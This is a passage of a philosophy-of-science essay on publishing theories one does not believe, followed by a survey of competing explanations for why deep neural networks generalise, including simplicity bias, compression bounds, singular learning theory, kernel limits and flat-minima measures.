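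This explains why Ellie should work on moth signals, but not why she should assert that moths signal. Fleisher defends public advocacy on the grounds that every theory deserves a fair hearing. Committed advocates build the strongest version of a theory, and they do not drop it at the first bad result, which may be misleading. He cites psychological experiments in which groups that began by disagreeing and then debated were better at finding the truth. He also discusses a dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, which some scientists assigned to a new human species and others to modern humans with a growth disorder. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argue that the dispute led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions, and made it harder for either to ignore objections.

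The evidence supports having capable defenders on each side. It gives weaker support to having defenders who privately doubt what they say, since the scientists who argued about the skeletons may well have believed their own theories. The comparison with a court also may not hold, because jurors know that a lawyer has taken a side and do not treat the closing speech as a sincere opinion, whereas readers may treat a scientific paper as one.

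### Publishing conclusions one does not believe

Alexandra Plakias argues in *Publishing without belief* (2019) that philosophers do nothing wrong when they publish claims they do not believe. She reasons that if an argument is interesting and well made, the author's opinion of it does not change its merit. Daily Nous' *Publishing Philosophy One Doesn't Believe* also reports her argument that requiring authors to know what they publish would favour those with lax standards for knowledge.

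Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, make a similar case for science. Philosophers of language have variously proposed that people should assert only what is true, what they know, what they have good grounds for, or what they believe. Dang and Bright think the main conclusion of a scientific paper can break all these rules and still be proper to publish. They imagine Zahra, who tests a new hypothesis by the best methods of her field. She knows that the existing research, taken together, does not support the hypothesis, and she does not think she has proved it. But she argues for it in a leading journal, and later work shows it was false. They think she acted exactly as a scientist should.

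Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and experiments by Charles Barkla supported them. Bragg wrote in print of "experimental proof" that gamma rays are material, but in a private letter to Arnold Sommerfeld in 1910 he said that he did not want to be dogmatic, and that his theory seemed to him only the best model anyone could devise at present. In 1912, physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, which showed that Bragg's theory was wrong.

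Bragg is a good example of someone who published a theory without fully believing it, but he did not think the rival theory was equally good. He told Sommerfeld that he thought his model was the best available, so he had a reason to prefer it. He also argued with Barkla in a long exchange of letters in *Nature*, where readers could see the evidence against him.

In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter defends the opposite rule, that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. He admits that the rule has drawbacks but thinks it benefits research overall. The most obvious complaint against people like Ellie is that they are insincere. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that endorsing a theory can be perfectly sincere because it does not deceive anyone. That is plausible if a field's members understand "the colours are signals" to mean something like "this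 is the theory I am defending", because they would then not be misled about what the author believes.

However, such a convention does not tell readers *why* the author has doubts. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, argues that leaving out the reasons is often a more important omission than leaving out the doubts. Some doubts have nothing to do with the particular claim. An author might doubt every philosophical theory because philosophers never agree, and readers of a paper on another subject do not need to know that. But if an author doubts a claim because its support has weaknesses, or because equally good evidence supports a rival, leaving out that reason withholds evidence readers need.

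Sarıhan imagines a philosopher who thinks torture is always wrong but finds a mistake in one popular objection to it. She publishes "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" without mentioning the objections she thinks succeed, and the article persuades many younger philosophers that torture is sometimes permissible. Each of its arguments might be worth publishing, but readers would have been better off with a paragraph about the other objections. Plakias says that such caveats could reduce an author's chance of publication. Even if she is right, omitting them still does harm, and journals have a reason to be more accepting of caveats.

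Fleisher has also accepted a limit on publishing without belief. According to Sarıhan, he allows it for claims meant to promote debate, but not for claims meant to add to the shared body of evidence, such as the results of a survey the author suspects is unreliable. Sarıhan objects that a claim can do both. A philosophical argument, for example, is meant to start a debate and to give readers evidence for its conclusion.

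Readers outside a field are easier to mislead. Dang and Bright restrict their argument to communication between scientists, and say that reports to policymakers on subjects such as climate change should meet a stricter standard. But anyone can read a scientific paper, and in a Nautilus article written during the pandemic, they acknowledge that many people expect published findings to be true and the researchers to believe them. A plain statement that the evidence supports a rival equally well would help everyone, including readers who don't understand a convention known only to specialists.

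### Admitting the tie or hiding it

Suppose a physicist thinks Deutsch's theories D and E explain everything known equally well, and that hardly anyone is working on D. She could say that E is just as good, make the strongest case for D, and propose an experiment that might expose a fault in E. Or she could claim that D is the better theory and leave out what she knows in favour of E.

The open version escapes Deutsch's charge of irrationality. The advocate claims only that D deserves more attention than it is getting, and the shortage of people working on it is a reason to think so. She doesn't need a reason to think D is better, because she doesn't claim that it is. If "advocating" a theory includes arguing that more people should work on it, Deutsch's second premise is false, because there can be reasons to prefer a theory for that purpose other than how well it explains the evidence.

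Deutsch's conclusion does apply to the claim that D is better. By her own account, D's advocate has no reason to think so, and she could not defend the claim if asked what was wrong with E. She might still gain from making it, perhaps by winning a grant, so her conduct may be better described as dishonest than irrational. "Irrational" better describes someone who sincerely insists that D is better while admitting that E is just as good in every respect. Ellie sometimes even asserts a theory she considers less likely than its rival. She misleads nobody if her colleagues know how to interpret such statements and her papers fairly present the case for the warning theory.

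Richard Jeffrey thought scientists should give society the probabilities of various hypotheses without favouring any of them, according to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003). A report that D and E are equally probable would be honest and useful to anyone who had to act on it. But reporting probabilities is not enough, because someone also has to work out what D predicts, answer mistaken objections to it and find experiments that could distinguish it from E.

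Deutsch's method of conjecture and criticism does not require anyone to claim that a tied theory is better. According to Deutsch, scientists do not accept theories in a separate step, and even a hunch or a wish can be a good enough motive to start looking for a new one. He also holds that experiments cannot refute a theory unless someone has a good rival explanation, so a physicist who develops E makes it possible to refute D, even if she doubts E herself. Karl Popper, whom Deutsch follows, thought that scientists need limited dogmatism, since nobody learns how good a theory is if its supporters give up too easily. That gives the physicist a reason to defend E stubbornly against criticisms, but she has to state them to answer them.

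## What is there to explain about deep learning, and which accounts compete?

Nearly all present-day AI relies on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Its researchers have divided their work among rival theories, much as Kitcher recommended. They all want to explain why large neural networks usually perform well on new data, even though countless networks that fit the training data just as well would perform badly.

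### How a network learns

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and, in many networks, passes on the total only if it is positive. A tiny network with one input x and one such unit computes

f(x) = v × max(0, wx),

where w and v are the weights. If w = 2 and v = 3, then f(x) is 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The weights w = 3 and v = 2 give exactly the same function. Large networks have far more redundancy of this kind, which several of the theories rely on.

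A common task is to label the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train a network on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 for testing. The training error is the share of training images the network labels wrongly, and the test error is the corresponding share of test images. Random guessing would give an error of about 90% on either set.

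Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. The computer measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones (a quantity called the loss), works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose there is one weight w, which starts at 1, and the loss is (2w − 6)². The slope of the loss at w = 1 is −16. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the slope from w, then w rises to 2.6, then to 2.92, and keeps getting closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard version, saves time by estimating the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

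### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with 1,649,402 weights still learned the random label of every training image. It labelled only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about as many as random guessing would. When they trained the same network in the same way on the true labels, it again learned every training label, but it also labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer than fitting the true ones.

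This was a problem for the usual explanation of good generalisation, which was that something prevents a successful network from fitting just anything. In its simplest form, the theory behind that explanation counts functions. If a learning method can choose from N functions and has n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new data exceeds its training error by at most

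√(ln(N/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives one percentage point. But a network that can fit any labels on 50,000 images has at least 10^50,000 functions to choose from, and the formula gives 107 percentage points. This guarantees nothing, because an error can never exceed 100%.

A more sophisticated count would not help. With random labels, the gap between training error and test error was 90 percentage points. Any guarantee that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples therefore has to allow for a gap that large, even when the labels are true. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress that this does not refute the classical theorems. The theorems give conditions under which a method is guaranteed to generalise, and a method can generalise without that guarantee.

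Techniques that discourage memorising do not solve the puzzle either. When Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights and trained on randomly cropped copies of the images, accuracy on the test images rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain is useful, but most of the network's accuracy did not depend on these techniques.

There are 10^10,000 ways to label the test images, and each is compatible with a perfect score on the training images, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same three points. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ask why training arrives at one of the tiny minority that generalise well. They separate this from the question of why some networks generalise better than others. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a plainer network with 1,735,178 weights also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but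 got only 52% of the test images right. A good explanation of why it scored 52% instead of 10% may not explain why the other network scored 86% instead of 52%.

### Random weights tend to give simple functions

One answer to the first question is that simple functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than complicated ones do. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of which the network could compute. The researchers chose the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The functions that appeared again and again were all simple, in the sense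 that a compression program could shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

Their central formula is an upper limit on the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the complexity of f, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The argument for the formula comes from the mathematics of computer programs and shows only that if networks favour some functions strongly, those functions must be simple. The evidence that networks do favour some functions strongly comes from the sampling.

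The bias has to be very strong, because complicated functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability of getting *some* function of complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

When α = 1 the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. When α = 0.9, functions that take 100 more bits to describe are together about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely as the simpler ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancel in ordinary networks.

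They also varied the strength of the bias. In networks with a particular type of unit, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker biases on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the correct function was simple, and neither kind did well when it was very complicated. A method that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

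The wider range of initial weights might also have affected gradient descent in some other way. To check, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The prior was the probability that random weights produce a given function. Every function that fits the training data perfectly has a likelihood of 1, so any preference among them must come from the prior. The predictions matched the main features of what gradient descent found, which makes it more likely that the prior was responsible. The calculation was possible because the network was tiny. For photographs, they could show only that weakening the bias made test results worse, as the theory predicts.

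This account explains why a network that could compute almost anything usually computes something simple. It assumes that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their share of the weight settings, and that the correct function is also simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling the second assumption an application of Occam's razor. The length of a description depends on the language, as with "grue", and they know of no theorem showing that an individual function generalises well because its description is short. Experiments measured the bias itself, so the objection doesn't cast doubt on it, but why real tasks have correct functions that are simple by the same measure still needs explaining.

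### Guarantees for networks that compress well

The classical guarantee fails because it treats every function a network could compute alike. We can instead give each function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If N functions share the probability equally, then P(h) = 1/N and this is the old formula. If the probabilities are unequal, functions with a high prior get a much better guarantee, however many others the network could have computed. Related results called PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") differ mainly in that they can cover a collection of functions instead of a single one. Wilson (2025) uses both kinds of result in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to argue that researchers never needed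 to rethink generalisation.

One convenient choice is Solomonoff's prior, which assigns a probability of about 2^−C to a network that a computer can store in C bits. Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training examples. If it compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), its error on new data is at most about 24%, with 95% confidence. If each of its 1.65 million weights takes 32 bits to store, the limit is more than 1,900%, which is useless. The guarantee therefore depends on how far one can compress the trained network, not on how many weights it has. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained an error limit of 16.6% for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10.

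The same calculation distinguishes true labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost always takes at least about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised them must contain at least that much information, so the calculated upper limit on its error is above 100% no matter how anyone compresses the network.

Wilson's more general idea is a "soft inductive bias", which means allowing every solution but favouring some of them. The example is a polynomial with powers of x up to a high limit J, which a computer fits by minimising

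misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j².

Here w_j is the weight on the j-th power of x, and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers carry a larger penalty. If the data lie on a straight line, the computer finds the line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise and the misfit counts heavily enough, it uses the higher powers to fit the noise. Wilson shows that a polynomial with powers up to 150 does both, so memorising noise while generalising from real patterns is not peculiar to neural networks.

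These bounds hold for any source of data, simple or not, as long as the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from it. Strictly, the function doesn't have to be simple either. Someone who gave a high prior to one extremely complicated function, and then found that it fitted the data, would get an equally good guarantee. Similarly, in the Bayesian treatment, the rigid theory that predicted outcome 37 was supported only because nobody had chosen it after seeing the result.

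The bounds do not explain why a compressible network fits the data, or why training finds it. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly object that the guarantees are good only when the networks that fit the data also compress well, which depends on the task. Wilson answers partly by citing evidence that neural networks and real-world data are both biased towards low complexity. That evidence supports the theory of Valle Pérez and colleagues as much as it supports Wilson's.

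### How fast the good region shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures redundancy near a particular solution. A network is "singular" partly because many different weights can give the same function, as w = 2, v = 3 and w = 3, v = 2 do in the one-unit network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, by asking how much of the surrounding weight space has a loss within some small tolerance ε of the minimum. In the simplest case the volume of this region is

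V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the first region by a factor of 16 but the second only by a factor of 2. Both solutions have two weights, but the weights in the second can be set much less precisely. In classical statistics, λ is always half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be far smaller, which is one reason counting weights overstates a network's complexity.

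The theory connects λ to Bayesian learning through a quantity called the free energy. For n training examples and a solution with average loss L, the free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

and the solution and its surroundings get a share of the posterior probability proportional to e^(−F). Suppose two solutions fit equally well but one has λ = 10 and the other λ = 12. With 50,000 examples, the first gets about 50,000², or 2.5 billion, times as much probability. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ in this way, as the quantity that decides which of several solutions with equal loss the posterior favours.

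A solution with a low λ can also rank higher at first despite a slightly worse fit. If its loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 2 lower, the formula ranks it above the more accurate solution until there are about 20,000 examples, and below it after that. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses λ to track sudden changes of this kind during learning. The theory also implies that when the number of examples, n, is large, a Bayesian's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n.

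Lau and colleagues estimated λ for an image network on CIFAR-10 while varying gradient descent's step size, the number of examples per batch, and momentum (how far each step continues in the direction of earlier ones). Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on the test images. This fits the theory, but the same settings may improve generalisation in other ways, so the result doesn't show that a lower λ caused the higher accuracy.

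The mathematics describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a very large amount of data, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent from a limited amount. λ is also hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact values for networks whose units only multiply and add and for some three-layer networks, and derives an upper limit for a wider class of three-layer networks. Researchers have to estimate λ for the networks people use in practice.

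### Very wide networks and harmless overfitting

Neural networks become easier to analyse as their layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitable initial weights, gradient descent turns a network into a much older kind of method, a kernel machine. It predicts the value at a new input x by comparing it with each training input x_j:

f(x) = Σ a_j K(x, x_j).

The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and the numbers a_j make the predictions match the training data. For a very wide network, K depends on how much changing each weight would move the outputs for both inputs together. K barely changes during training, so mathematicians can calculate what the network will learn.

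A kernel machine can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. For example, the five readings used above to illustrate Akaike's rule were −0.5, 2, 2, 2 and 4.5 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose K(x, x′) is xx′, plus 1 if x and x′ are equal. The fitted function is then the straight line 0.97x, except for a spike at each reading that makes up the difference between the line and that reading. The function therefore passes through all five readings, but at x = 5 it predicts 4.8, close to the 5 that the best straight line predicts, whereas the cubic that fits all the readings predicts 12.

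Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin found a similar division into a simple part and a spiky part in models with very many inputs and in simplified two-layer networks. In these models, the spikes have some width and come from many weak features that can match the errors in the training data but hardly affect predictions for new inputs.

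Whether the overfitting is harmless depends on the task. In the example, the kernel learns 30/31 of the linear trend, where 30 is the strength of the trend in the kernel (the sum of the squares of x) and the extra 1 is the size of the spikes. It would learn only one eleventh of a pattern with strength 0.1 and fit the rest with spikes. So a kernel machine generalises well if the correct function consists mainly of patterns that are strong in its kernel. Memorising errors can also make predictions worse. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

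Kernel theory gives the most exact predictions of any of these accounts. Mingard and colleagues accept that it shows *how* a kernel has to match its task, but say it does not explain *why* the match is so often good. The theory also assumes that the kernel K stays fixed, while practical networks develop new features as they train, which probably helps explain why they do better than kernel machines on large datasets.

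### What the data contribute

An account that describes only networks cannot be complete, because all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task. If a method has seen the labels of 64 of the 128 inputs, there are 2⁶⁴ ways to label the rest, and any given unseen input is "yes" in half of them and "no" in the other half. A network does better than chance only because the tasks people give it are not typical of all possible tasks.

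Mingard and colleagues measure the influence of the data separately from that of the network. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

If ε is 10% and m is 64, that is about 0.1%. The training data therefore rule out most functions that are far from the correct one, whatever the network. A preference for simple functions then helps if the correct function is simple and does harm otherwise.

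It is less clear *why* real tasks suit neural networks. One possible answer is that nature is simple, which Sterkenburg and colleagues think is too sweeping to explain much. They also suggest that people may create some of the order when they collect, sort and label data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward have a more specific proposal for photographs. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, the parts of natural images have characteristic statistical relations that persist across scales, and deep networks are good at detecting them.

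A specific proposal is easier to test, since a network should do worse on data without those relations, but it explains less. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the usual bias towards simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of numbers. Perhaps no single property of data explains success on images, tables and language.

### Which accounts can be true together?

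Two other popular accounts concern flat minima and the implicit bias of gradient descent. Flat minima are settings of the weights where small changes hardly raise the training error. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions that fit the data and not others. The main alternative to the implicit bias account is the volume hypothesis, which says that solutions that generalise well fill most of the weight space that fits the data, so almost any method of finding a fit would reach one.

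These theories are not all rivals in the way that Bohm's and Everett's are. Valle Pérez and colleagues combined two of them in a single formula. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If training picks from the fitting weights at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

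Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with two possible labels, and δ = 0.05. If random weights produced every labelling equally often, P(U) would be 2^−1000 and the upper limit on the error would be 51%, no better than tossing a coin. If the bias towards simple functions raises P(U) to 2^−200, the limit drops to 14%. The bias explains why P(U) is high for simple tasks, and the PAC-Bayes bound explains why a high P(U) leads to good generalisation. The kernel approach also contributes, because Valle Pérez and colleagues used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to estimate P(U) for larger networks.

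Other accounts also overlap. Lau and colleagues calculate that λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when the tolerance is halved, so it is related to compressed size. Wilson argues that flat solutions are easier to compress because they tolerate rounding of the weights. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, not as a competing explanation. Explanations based on compression and on simple functions may therefore be correct descriptions of the same networks in different terms.

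The accounts conflict over what gradient descent contributes. The formula with P(U) assumes that gradient descent picks from the fitting weights roughly at random. If its implicit bias is the main reason why networks generalise, that assumption is badly wrong, and a network with randomly chosen fitting weights should do much worse than a trained one. Mingard and colleagues think that the preference for simple functions explains why networks generalise at all, but that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, including some behind the success of large language models.

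Researchers also disagree about whether kernels that stay fixed during training can explain networks that learn new features. By contrast, the dispute over whether deep learning is mysterious is partly about what counts as an explanation. Wilson is satisfied by a theorem that guarantees a low error for networks that compress well, while Sterkenburg and colleagues also want to know why such networks fit the data, though both sides can accept every formula above.

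Wilson offers soft inductive bias as a principle that unifies these phenomena. It covers the polynomial, kernel machines and neural networks, but is too general to predict which solutions a given network will favour. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on why overparameterised networks work so well, and Sterkenburg and colleagues still considered the debate far from settled in August 2026. A month later, Levine's survey of open problems for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), included the question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

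### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Two trained networks can also fit the same evidence equally well. One might recognise cows by their shape and the other by the grass around them. If every cow in the training and test photographs stands on grass, and no photograph without a cow shows grass, both networks get perfect scores, but only the first will recognise a cow on a beach.

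The statistician Leo Breiman described this kind of tie in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. In his example, a statistician wants to predict something from the best five of 30 measured quantities. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting formulas may be almost equally accurate, yet each gives a different impression of which quantities matter.

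In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed how much such ties matter in practice, and called the problem underspecification. They trained copies of the same image network that differed only in their random starting points. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or otherwise altered images. Networks for detecting eye disease likewise differed more on scans from a type of camera not used in the training data.

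Engineers can break a tie between two trained networks, which are two ways of labelling images, by collecting the right images, such as cows on beaches. Breaking a tie between simplicity bias and the implicit bias of gradient descent, two theories about why training works, takes experiments on networks. Settling one need not settle the other. Both cow networks generalise perfectly in the usual sense, since they make no errors on new photographs from the same source. A farmer could have a complete theory of generalisation in that sense, which explains why both networks succeed, and still not know which one to use.

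Still, how networks behave on unfamiliar data may help to test the theories. If training favours simple functions, networks should rely on the grass whenever it is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a very simple system succeeds on a hard problem, even on held-out test data, it is probably using a shortcut like this, which will fail when the system is used elsewhere. A preference for simple functions could then explain some of the failures on the beach as well as the good results on the test images.

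## Do flat minima explain why networks generalise?

According to a popular account of deep learning, training ends in flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly raise the training error, and these settings generalise well. The computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the idea in the 1990s.

Researchers measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, in several ways. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so moving one weight a small distance d raises the loss by about ½L″d², where L″ is the second derivative, or curvature. A network with N weights has an N × N table of second derivatives, the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. Other measures are the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum and the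 volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low.

The main argument for flat minima concerns description length. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss stays low if the weight is within 1/8 of its best value. Eight evenly spaced values are enough to specify it that closely, which takes 3 bits. If the weight has to be within 1/16, specifying it takes 16 values, or 4 bits. In a network with N weights, a minimum twice as wide along every weight therefore saves N bits. Solomonoff's prior halves with each extra bit, so it makes the wider minimum 2^N times as probable. The wider minimum also fills 2^N times as much of the weight space, so a random search is more likely to hit it. Short descriptions also lead to good PAC-Bayes guarantees. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber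 did not think flatness alone ensured a short description, and wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

Interest revived in 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches of examples led to sharper minima and worse test results than training with small batches.

### Changing the sharpness without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that these measures can give different results for networks that behave identically. Take the tiny network f(x) = v × max(0, wx), and train it on a single example with input 1 and correct output 6. For positive w, the loss is

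(vw − 6)².

The weights w = 2 and v = 3 reduce the loss to zero. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 gives w = 20 and v = 0.3, and the network still computes 6x for every positive x. Adding 0.1 to v raises the first network's output on the example to 6.2 and its loss to 0.04, but it raises the second's output to 8 and its loss to 4. Without that change, the trace of the Hessian, 2(v² + w²), is 26 for the first network and about 800 for the second, yet both must generalise equally well because they give the same output for every input.

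The same rescaling works between the layers of much larger networks of this type. Dinh and colleagues proved that it can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum as high as one likes. Volume also fails as a measure of flatness. Every minimum in the example counts as equally flat, because the region of low loss stretches endlessly along the curve vw = 6 and so has infinite area.

Sharpness also depends on how we write the weights down. Suppose the loss has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 8, both with a second derivative of 2. If we record the cube root u of each weight instead, the networks are the same, but the second derivative at each minimum is multiplied by (dw/du)² = 9u⁴, which makes it 18 at the first and 288 at the second. Van Fraassen's cube factory raised the same difficulty for the principle of indifference, and "grue" raised it for simplicity.

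These examples show that a network doesn't need low sharpness, on the usual measures, to generalise well. Low sharpness could still correlate with good generalisation among networks produced by ordinary training, which doesn't involve multiplying one layer by 10. Dinh and colleagues accepted that researchers had observed such a correlation.

The description-length argument also holds after the rescaling in the tiny network. The weight v now needs ten times finer precision, which takes about 3.3 more bits, but w can have errors ten times as large, which takes about 3.3 fewer, so the total stays the same. The total may change if one layer has more weights than the other. It doesn't change if we store every weight to the same number of significant digits, because the permitted error then scales with the weight.

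### Measures that ignore rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same idea. It measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. If we raise both weights of the tiny network by 10%, the output becomes 6 × 1.1² = 7.26 and the loss about 1.59, whether the weights start at 2 and 3 or at 20 and 0.3. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual rescalings leave this measure unchanged in modern image networks too. Multiplying all of a classifier's final scores by 10 doesn't change which label scores highest, but it can lower the loss and the measured sharpness, so researchers also divide the scores by their spread.

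This was a reasonable response to the counterexample. Two weight settings that give the same function must generalise equally well, so a measure meant to explain generalisation should give both the same value. But many measures meet this requirement, and they can give conflicting results.

Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a simple network that computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each β is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, adaptive sharpness is the sum of the sizes of the βs when averaged over random changes to the weights, and the size of the largest β for the worst change. The solution (1, 0, 0) is flatter on average than (½, ½, ½), because its sum is 1 rather than 1.5, but it is sharper in the worst case, because its largest β is 1 rather than ½. The sum is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the largest β is better if they all do, so choosing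 the right measure of flatness requires knowing something about the data.

### Comparing thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures, including several kinds of sharpness. They trained networks with every combination of three values for seven settings, including batch size, learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent) and depth. This produced 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same low loss, so that a measure could not predict generalisation just by reflecting how well each network fitted the training data.

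Each measure's score was the share of pairs of networks it ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The best measure, a form of sharpness that accounts for the size of the weights, scored 0.48, which means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.18, and a measure based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.54, so both ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly.

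Jiang and colleagues warned that a high score could be misleading, because a larger learning rate might lead to flatter minima and, separately, to better generalisation. They therefore checked whether each measure still carried information about generalisation when they held one or two training settings fixed. The same form of sharpness did best again, but scored only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

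*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. The paper tested 24 measures on pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, making 1.6 million comparisons and discarding those where the difference in test results could easily have been chance. Each measure had at least one change of setting for which it ranked the networks wrongly every time. One measure based on flatness did well when depth increased from 3 to 4, but failed completely when depth increased from 4 to 5.

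This test is very strict, because even if flatness improves generalisation, a change in depth could affect generalisation in some other way that outweighs this benefit. But the result shows that flatness alone cannot explain why one network generalises better than another.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a quantity can predict generalisation without causing it. Their example is the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Under its training rule, a smaller total size of the weights goes with a wider gap, so this size can help to predict how well the classifier generalises. But doubling all the weights after training doubles their total size without changing any classification. The rescaling of Dinh and colleagues similarly changes a network's sharpness without changing its outputs.

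Most of this evidence came from fairly small image networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied larger networks, including transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Among 56 transformers trained on the large image collection ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random choices made during training. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

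Experiments on smaller networks suggested what had gone wrong. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks (an older design for images) and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10. For the convolutional networks, sharpness predicted test error well within groups that used the same techniques for altering the training images, but poorly across groups. In both designs, higher learning rates were associated with lower sharpness. High learning rates often help a network that starts from random weights, but they can harm one already trained on a much larger dataset by overwriting features that would have helped with unfamiliar images. Among 72 versions of such a network, the flatter ones did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual pictures. Learning rate could therefore explain both the earlier success of sharpness and its later failure, the kind of misleading correlation Jiang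 and colleagues had warned about.

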